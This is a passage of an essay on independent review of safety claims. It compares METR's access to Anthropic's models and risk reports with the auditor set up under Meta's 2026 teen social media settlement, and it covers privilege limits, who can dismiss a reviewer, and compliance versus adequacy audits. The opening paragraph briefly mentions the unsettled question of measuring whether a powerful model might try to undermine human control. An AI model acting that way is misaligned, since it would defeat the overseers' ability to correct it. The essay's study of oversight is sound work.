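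That is a serious reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards this way, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. The companion-app firm's 12% figure is much easier to check. Anyone with the 200 slang messages and the filter's responses could do it in an afternoon, so the firm would have little excuse for asking outsiders to trust a reviewer's word.

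### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Anthropic invited METR in, whereas Meta must accept an auditor under the settlement that ended the states' trial in August 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed it as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. It covers 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost of the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable terms. Meta must also restrict teenagers' night-time access and hide like counts from them by default. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

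Under its settlement, Meta must agree on an independent auditor with a bipartisan committee of at most six attorney-general offices. The auditor can examine the staff, systems, "raw data", internal documents and communications needed to judge whether Meta is complying with the terms, and can take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding, though the courts can still enforce the settlement itself (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

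JURIST also reports that the auditor can see only nonprivileged material. If Meta's own lawyers decide which material is privileged, as a litigant's lawyers normally do at first, the auditor will depend on the kind of privilege claims that led the federal court to appoint a special master. The auditor should at least ask for a list of everything Meta withholds.

Under the limit, an auditor could still compare versions of a document. For the presentation from which counsel removed data before Instagram's chief executive saw it, the auditor could ask for the slides from before and after the removal, but not for counsel's advice.

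Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers regard the auditor as a key part of the deal, although nobody thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico, which won its own court order against Meta earlier that month, couldn't get an auditor. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent verification was important, but he expected the states to have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents probably wouldn't see the data. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST. A summary can mislead in the same way as the companion-app firm's assessment, so the committee should compare each one with the full report before it is published.

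The audit's scope also limits what it can show. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its rules, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the rules are good enough. Meta's auditor will mostly do the former. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the settlement doesn't cover infinite scroll, so Meta could pass every audit without changing that feature. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects to one of the rules, which requires adults as well as teenagers to go through age estimation. At the companion-app firm, a compliance reviewer could honestly report that the filter had met the 5% limit, but only an adequacy reviewer would have to ask whether the test messages sounded like teenagers.

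### Who can dismiss the reviewer

A reviewer who finds something awkward also has to be free to report it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably exclude it.

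The point about authority is correct. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access. The point about friendship is harder to judge. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also criticised Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February 2026 report, concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. That is some evidence of independence, but where a company can veto publication, outsiders see only the reviews it allows.

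Anthropic has since given up much of that control. Under terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may still redact some information, including customer data and privileged material. METR agreed to the October review before these terms existed.

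A reviewer's independence depends less on who pays than on who can dismiss the reviewer and who decides what to publish. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms pay their own auditors, and Pornhub's auditor still found it non-compliant two years in a row. Homewood and colleagues include law firms among the possible reviewers, but a company that hires one might later claim that the findings are privileged. The contract should rule out such a claim before the work starts.

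For its November documents, METR was able to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Regulators could require a similar statement from anyone who reviews a safety assessment. For the companion app, it might read: "The firm withheld one legal memo from us. We read every draft and interviewed the whole team. Two people opposed the launch, and the final assessment omits this."
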